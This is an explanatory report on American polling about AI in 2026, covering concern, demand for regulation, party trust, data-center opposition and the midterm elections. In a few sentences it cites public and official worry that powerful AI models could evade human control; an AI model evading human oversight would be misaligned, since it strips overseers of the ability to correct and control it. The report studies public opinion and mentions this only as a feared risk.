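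Polls that repeat the same questions over several years are better evidence about general attitudes. Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. But the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

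Quinnipiac found a larger change. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%, partly because the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people who gave an opinion, the increase was smaller but still substantial, from 54% to 62%. Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University (2026) also found that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes.

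Both surveys compare 2026 with 2025, so they can't show whether opinion changed between January and October. They make it plausible that more people objected to AI's pace in 2026 than a year earlier, but neither included a direct question about that.

Most voters already favored slowing AI before 2026. Public Citizen cites an August 2023 YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 72% of voters preferred to slow the development of AI. That was six points more than the share who agreed with Ipsos's statement in March 2026, though the questions differed.

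## What voters wanted done about AI and how politicians responded in 2026

In 2026 most American voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, but few thought either party had the right approach. In the November midterms, about seven in ten voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. The most prominent AI issue in the campaign was the local question of whether to build more data centers, the large computer facilities that AI systems run on.

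### Opinion of AI in April

Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters between April 17 and 20. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 43% had a favorable opinion of AI and 54% an unfavorable one. In June 2025, 43% called AI good for society, but that was a different question, so the matching figures don't show that opinion stayed the same.

Fox also asked whether AI helps or hurts in six areas:

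| Area | Helps | Hurts | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's privacy | 13% | 63% | 23% |
| US job creation | 21% | 56% | 21% |
| The national economy | 27% | 42% | 30% |
| People's daily lives | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Voters' own personal lives | 26% | 30% | 43% |
| US competitiveness with other countries | 38% | 32% | 29% |

The first three results are clearly negative. In the other three, "helps" and "hurts" are at most six points apart, which is close to the margin of error for that gap, about five points.

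The share of voters who said AI had harmed them personally rose from 20% in January to 30% in April, while the share who said it had helped them stayed at 26%. The increase is about twice the margin of error for a change between the two polls. Some of it may come from the question format, because the April question was one of a set that also covered privacy and jobs.

Voters under 30 seem to have moved even further. In January, 45% said AI had helped them and 28% said it had harmed them. In April, in every area, including their own lives, more said AI hurts than helps. But if each poll had about 100 voters under 30, the margin of error for a change in the gap between "helped" and "harmed" is more than 20 points, so some or all of that shift could be due to chance.

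Republicans liked AI better than other voters did. Balara reports that 53% of them had a favorable opinion, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavorable one. Opinion also varied by income, and 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favorable view.

When Fox asked which party would handle AI better, 51% of voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. That 5-point lead is within its margin of error of about 6 points, so neither party had a clear advantage. Independents preferred the Democrats by 54% to 46%, and 13% of Republicans also chose the Democrats.

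### Regulation in the May poll

A month later, Fox asked 1,002 registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation. Forty percent said extremely urgent, and 37% said very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

As in 2023, many voters must have wanted federal regulation while doubting that the government would do it well. If 63% still had that doubt, as in January, at least 40% of voters (77 + 63 − 100) held both views.

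Eighty percent of voters said regulation should put protecting the public interest first, while 19% chose promoting innovation. Fox found the same split in December, when it asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of China. Majorities of Democrats (83%), independents (82%) and Republicans (77%) put the public interest first.

Young voters answered the two questions differently. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than average to choose careful development. In May, only 66% of them put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of voters aged 65 and over, and 69% called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of the older group. One possible reason is that innovation appeals to young people more than a race with China does. The December result alone is weak evidence that young voters are especially cautious about AI.

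Voters wanted more than one institution to take responsibility for AI. In the May poll, 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the federal government should and 39% said state governments should. Voters could give this answer for more than one institution. In December, when they had to pick the one institution they trusted most to regulate AI, none got more than 28%.

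Balara reports that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and the same share of Republicans favored acting alone.

Different wording produced a different result three weeks later. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11. According to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it. Republicans also supported it, 49% to 33%. AIPI compared the idea to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, gave arguments on both sides, and included a "not sure" option, which 19% chose. Republicans may support shared safety standards for a dangerous technology and still prefer independence in general.

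### Whether demand for regulation grew

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked US adults in February and March, and again in June and July, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

| | Too little, Feb–Mar | Too little, Jun–Jul |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 68% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |

The share who said "too much" was 8% in both waves. The share who said "too little" rose 2.5 points before rounding, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center gives a 95% confidence interval of −2.1 to +7.2 points, so the true change could have been zero.

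Because 1,241 people took part in both waves, Annenberg could also test for change by comparing each person's two answers, which removes chance differences in who was sampled each time. This method gives an increase of 3.4 points, with an interval of −0.3 to +7.1. The interval only just includes zero, so a small rise is likely and a large one is unlikely.

In the first wave, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country still said the government had done too little to regulate it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Fifty-two percent of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and a third were not sure.

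### Priorities and party trust in the autumn

In the AP-NORC poll of September 24–28, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly. Respondents also rated how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a report by the Associated Press (AP), gives approximate results. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high priority to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

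AP-NORC's respondents could call every goal important, while Fox asked its respondents to choose between innovation and protecting the public. Only 19% of Fox's respondents chose innovation, but about half of AP-NORC's called it highly important. Many people evidently want innovation but rank it below safety.

Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, and Fortune reports that 67% disapproved. Those ratings probably reflect views of Trump more than views of AI policy, because his overall ratings were almost the same. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 30% of adults approved of his performance as president and 68% disapproved, in a survey that began the day AP-NORC's ended.

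The Democrats did not benefit. Pew and AP-NORC both asked about the parties and reported how many people chose neither:

| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | Which party would handle AI better? | 51% | 46% | – |
| Pew, July | Which party do you agree with on AI policy? | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| AP-NORC, September | Which party do you trust to handle AI better? | 23% | 21% | 39% |

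The questions are paraphrased. Almost everyone in the Fox poll chose a party, probably because the pollsters did not offer "neither" as an answer. So more than half of each party's support in that poll may have come from guesses or habit rather than a judgment about AI.

Pew asked the same question about 12 policy areas, and AI had by far the largest share of respondents who agreed with neither party (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). The budget deficit came second, at 33%.

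Annenberg also found weaker party loyalty on AI when it asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to say Harris would have done better on AI regulation, a large gap but the smallest of the eight. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that either party could gain by convincing the public that its approach was correct.

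### The claim of a mandate for regulation

Campaigners for regulation argue that results like these give politicians a mandate to act. Public Citizen, for example, describes voter support for a crackdown on AI as overwhelming. AIPI's June survey contains some of the most detailed evidence for this view, because it asked people to choose between specific policies:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
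|---|---|---|---|
| Required or voluntary government review of advanced models | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Regulatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Regulatory guardrails or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support crossed party lines. Among Republicans, 62% preferred required review and 77% preferred guardrails to no regulation.

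AIPI's wording arguably favored regulation. It mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control when describing guardrails, and described no regulation as leaving users with all the responsibility for illegal activity. Few people would choose the second after reading both. Campaigners can reply that the result does not depend on this wording, because two-thirds of adults answered "too little" to an Annenberg question that described no dangers and also offered "too much" and "about the right amount."

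Voters preferred a temporary ban on developing more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21%. The second result suggests that many chose the ban over no regulation because it was the only form of regulation offered, so the poll may not show a mandate to halt development.

AIPI also found that 82% agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Campaigners could cite this as support for a conditional pause, but the figure probably overstates support because the statement, like the Ipsos one about slowing AI down, mentioned no drawback and offered no alternative. The polls are much stronger evidence that people want binding rules than that they want a halt, even though most say AI is moving too fast.

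### The argument about China and growth

By October, Fortune reports, Trump had opposed a slowdown over concerns that China would gain an advantage. AIPI told its respondents in June that others in the executive branch had argued the government should focus on helping American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors.

Some polling supports the White House's position. In AIPI's own survey, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized giving developers the freedom to innovate. In Fox's April poll, competitiveness was the only area where more voters thought AI helps than hurts. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell AP-NORC that competing with China and growing the economy were highly important.

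Most voters want both an advantage over China and safety rules, which is a problem for the White House. AIPI told people that some leaders wanted to stay ahead of foreign competitors, then asked them to choose between helping companies develop AI quickly and reviewing advanced models for serious risks. Respondents preferred review by 69% to 19%, and Republicans preferred it by 62% to 23%. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the AP that competition with China was no reason to be less humane about AI.

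The White House can reply that polls don't show whether slowing down would help China. That depends on how far ahead American companies are, how quickly Chinese companies could catch up and whether China would slow down too. Most voters have no special knowledge of these things. A president who thinks slowing down would help China has a reason to resist public opinion, though that doesn't justify claiming public support.

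In an Annenberg survey, 43% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on "U.S. competition with China," and 5% expected a positive one. This result is hard to interpret because a negative impact could mean that the United States falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more hostile. In its press release, the Annenberg Public Policy Center describes the item as being about relations between the two countries.

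The growth argument has a different weakness, which is that many voters don't expect to benefit. In April, 42% told Fox that AI hurts the national economy and 27% said it helps, while 56% said it hurts job creation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. For truck drivers like him, faster growth in AI means a greater risk of losing their jobs.

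The industry was also divided, and some of its leaders were closer to the campaigners' position than to the president's. Fortune reports that even leaders of companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

### Broad opinion and low salience

Both arguments assume that voters care enough about AI to reward or punish politicians for how they handle it. Sceptics of issue polling doubt this. They point out that people will give pollsters an opinion on almost anything, and that those who call regulation urgent may still vote entirely on other issues. How much an issue matters to voters compared with others is usually called its salience.

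Many congressional staffers shared this doubt. For *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News asked senior staffers in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of those staffers, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, 74% the economy and 37% healthcare. Only 6% named AI or data centers, with almost no difference between Democratic (7%) and Republican (5%) staffers.

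Voters' own answers were similar to these predictions. In July, Pew asked registered voters to say in their own words which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress in their district to talk about. Daniller and colleagues report that 29% named an economic issue, 9% government ethics and reform, 7% immigration and 5% healthcare. AI is not on their list of topics named by at least 4% of voters.

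AI was therefore rarely the first thing on voters' minds, even in a year when two-thirds of adults thought the government had done too little about it. The share who cared about AI could still have been 4% or more, because the question allowed only one issue, and a voter who feared losing a job to AI might have answered "the economy".

Other pre-election surveys found the same top issues. In Pew's survey of late September and early October, Kiley and colleagues found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, while 73% said this of the future of democracy and 68% of healthcare. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the leading issues in Gallup's survey were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in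 which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

One good reply from campaigners is that voters' priorities can change. In June, 74% of likely voters told AIPI that AI would become a more important political issue, while 15% said it would become less important. People are not very good at predicting what they will care about, but these answers suggest that few see AI as a passing concern.

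The other reply is that an issue can matter in a close race without being most voters' top concern. If 3% of voters switch from one candidate to the other because of AI, the gap changes by 6 points, since each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds it to the other. A national poll on the most important issue could easily miss a group that small. Finding out whether such a group existed in 2026 requires looking at how people voted.

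### What AI did and did not decide in November

Democrats regained control of Congress in the midterms on November 3. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that economic issues, which had helped Trump win in 2024, hurt his party in 2026.

The AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, supports that account. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including healthcare, immigration and the war with Iran, so AI can't have been the top issue for more than a small part of the electorate.

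Trump was a much bigger influence. WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), another AP report, says that about four in ten voters wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, and just under two in ten wanted it to express support.

About seven in ten voters under 30 backed the Democratic candidate for the House, after splitting almost evenly between Trump and Harris in 2024. Young people had also become more pessimistic about AI and work, but opposition to Trump explains the swing without AI, since most voters under 30 told the AP that they were voting to oppose him. They also made up only about one in ten voters.

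AI did affect how people thought about one local issue, data centers. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called them a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed building one in their community, both nationally and in every state with a closely fought Senate race.

This result is compatible with the polls on top issues because the questions measure different things. A voter can call five or six issues major factors but name only one as the most important. The CBS result shows that many voters considered data centers when they voted, while the AP result limits how many could have ranked them first.

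It is harder to say whether data centers changed anyone's vote. Most people who opposed them voted for Democrats, and CBS News says the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. But Democrats were already more likely to dislike data centers, so these voters may have supported the party regardless of the issue.

Republican voters are the better test, because their view of data centers conflicted with their party loyalty. Most opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so few can have switched parties over it. Some may have stayed home, which an exit poll can't detect, and a small number of switchers could still have mattered in a close local race. Comparing Republican candidates who supported data centers with similar ones who opposed them would give a clearer answer than the national exit poll.

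### Why data centers became a political issue

Opinion on data centers changed far more during 2026 than opinion on regulation. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two survey waves, the share of adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and support fell from 21% to 14%. The estimated rise in opposition was 11.8 points, with a confidence interval of 6.9 to 16.6, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Among people interviewed in both waves, the rise was 12.5 points. Opposition grew by 15 points among Republicans, to 54%, and by 12 among Democrats, to 69%.

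Concern about the environment was probably one reason voters turned against data centers. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact in 2026, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of that increase, so it does not explain why Republicans turned against data centers too. One Republican interviewed for the article, Eriech Tapia of Virginia, thought data centers helped the country compete but worried about their electricity use.

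Data centers are also easier to vote on than AI in general. A voter may not know whether a candidate's plan for testing AI models is good, but can see a building site and an electricity bill. In the autumn, 61% of registered voters told Pew they disliked elected officials who support building data centers in their area, and only 8% liked them. Kiley and colleagues found that even among Republican voters, 44% disliked such officials and 14% liked them.

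Elected officials could learn more from that result than from most AI polls, because it links a specific decision to voters' opinion of the person who makes it. Few voters can have expected officials to be rewarded for supporting strict AI rules when half the public agreed with neither party on the subject.

### How Washington responded

Federal policy shifted somewhat after December 2025, when Trump signed an order against state AI laws. By June 2026, according to the descriptions AIPI gave its respondents, the government was working with major AI companies so that government experts could test the most advanced models before release. Some White House officials were considering an executive order to create a more formal safety review.

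Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect employees of AI companies who report safety risks or violations of the law. In the AIPI survey, 69% supported the bill and 14% opposed it. Congress was also considering a bill to require safety tests before companies release the most powerful systems.

Trump's opposition in the autumn to a slowdown did not rule out safety reviews, because a government can test models before release and still want companies to build them as fast as possible. A safety review therefore might not satisfy voters who wanted AI to slow down.

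Public opinion probably wasn't the main reason officials became interested in reviewing models, since voters' demand for regulation was neither new nor clearly growing. Three-quarters of voters had called federal regulation important as early as April 2023, and demand hardly changed between Annenberg's two waves. The stated reasons for the proposals were about security. AIPI told respondents that some officials had recently begun to worry that the most advanced models could create serious national security risks if companies released them without review. The planned tests would check whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

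The AP's October report linked the debate about slowing down to a growing concern that powerful models could evade human control. Officials could have had that concern regardless of the poll results.

The approaching election complicates this explanation, since politicians pay more attention to what voters want when an election is near. Public opinion may also have made it easier for officials to act on their security concerns, because a safety review was unlikely to lose them votes. The influence of voters is easier to see in the case of data centers. Opposition to them rose sharply before the campaign's final months, and Fortune reports that by October they had become prominent in major races.
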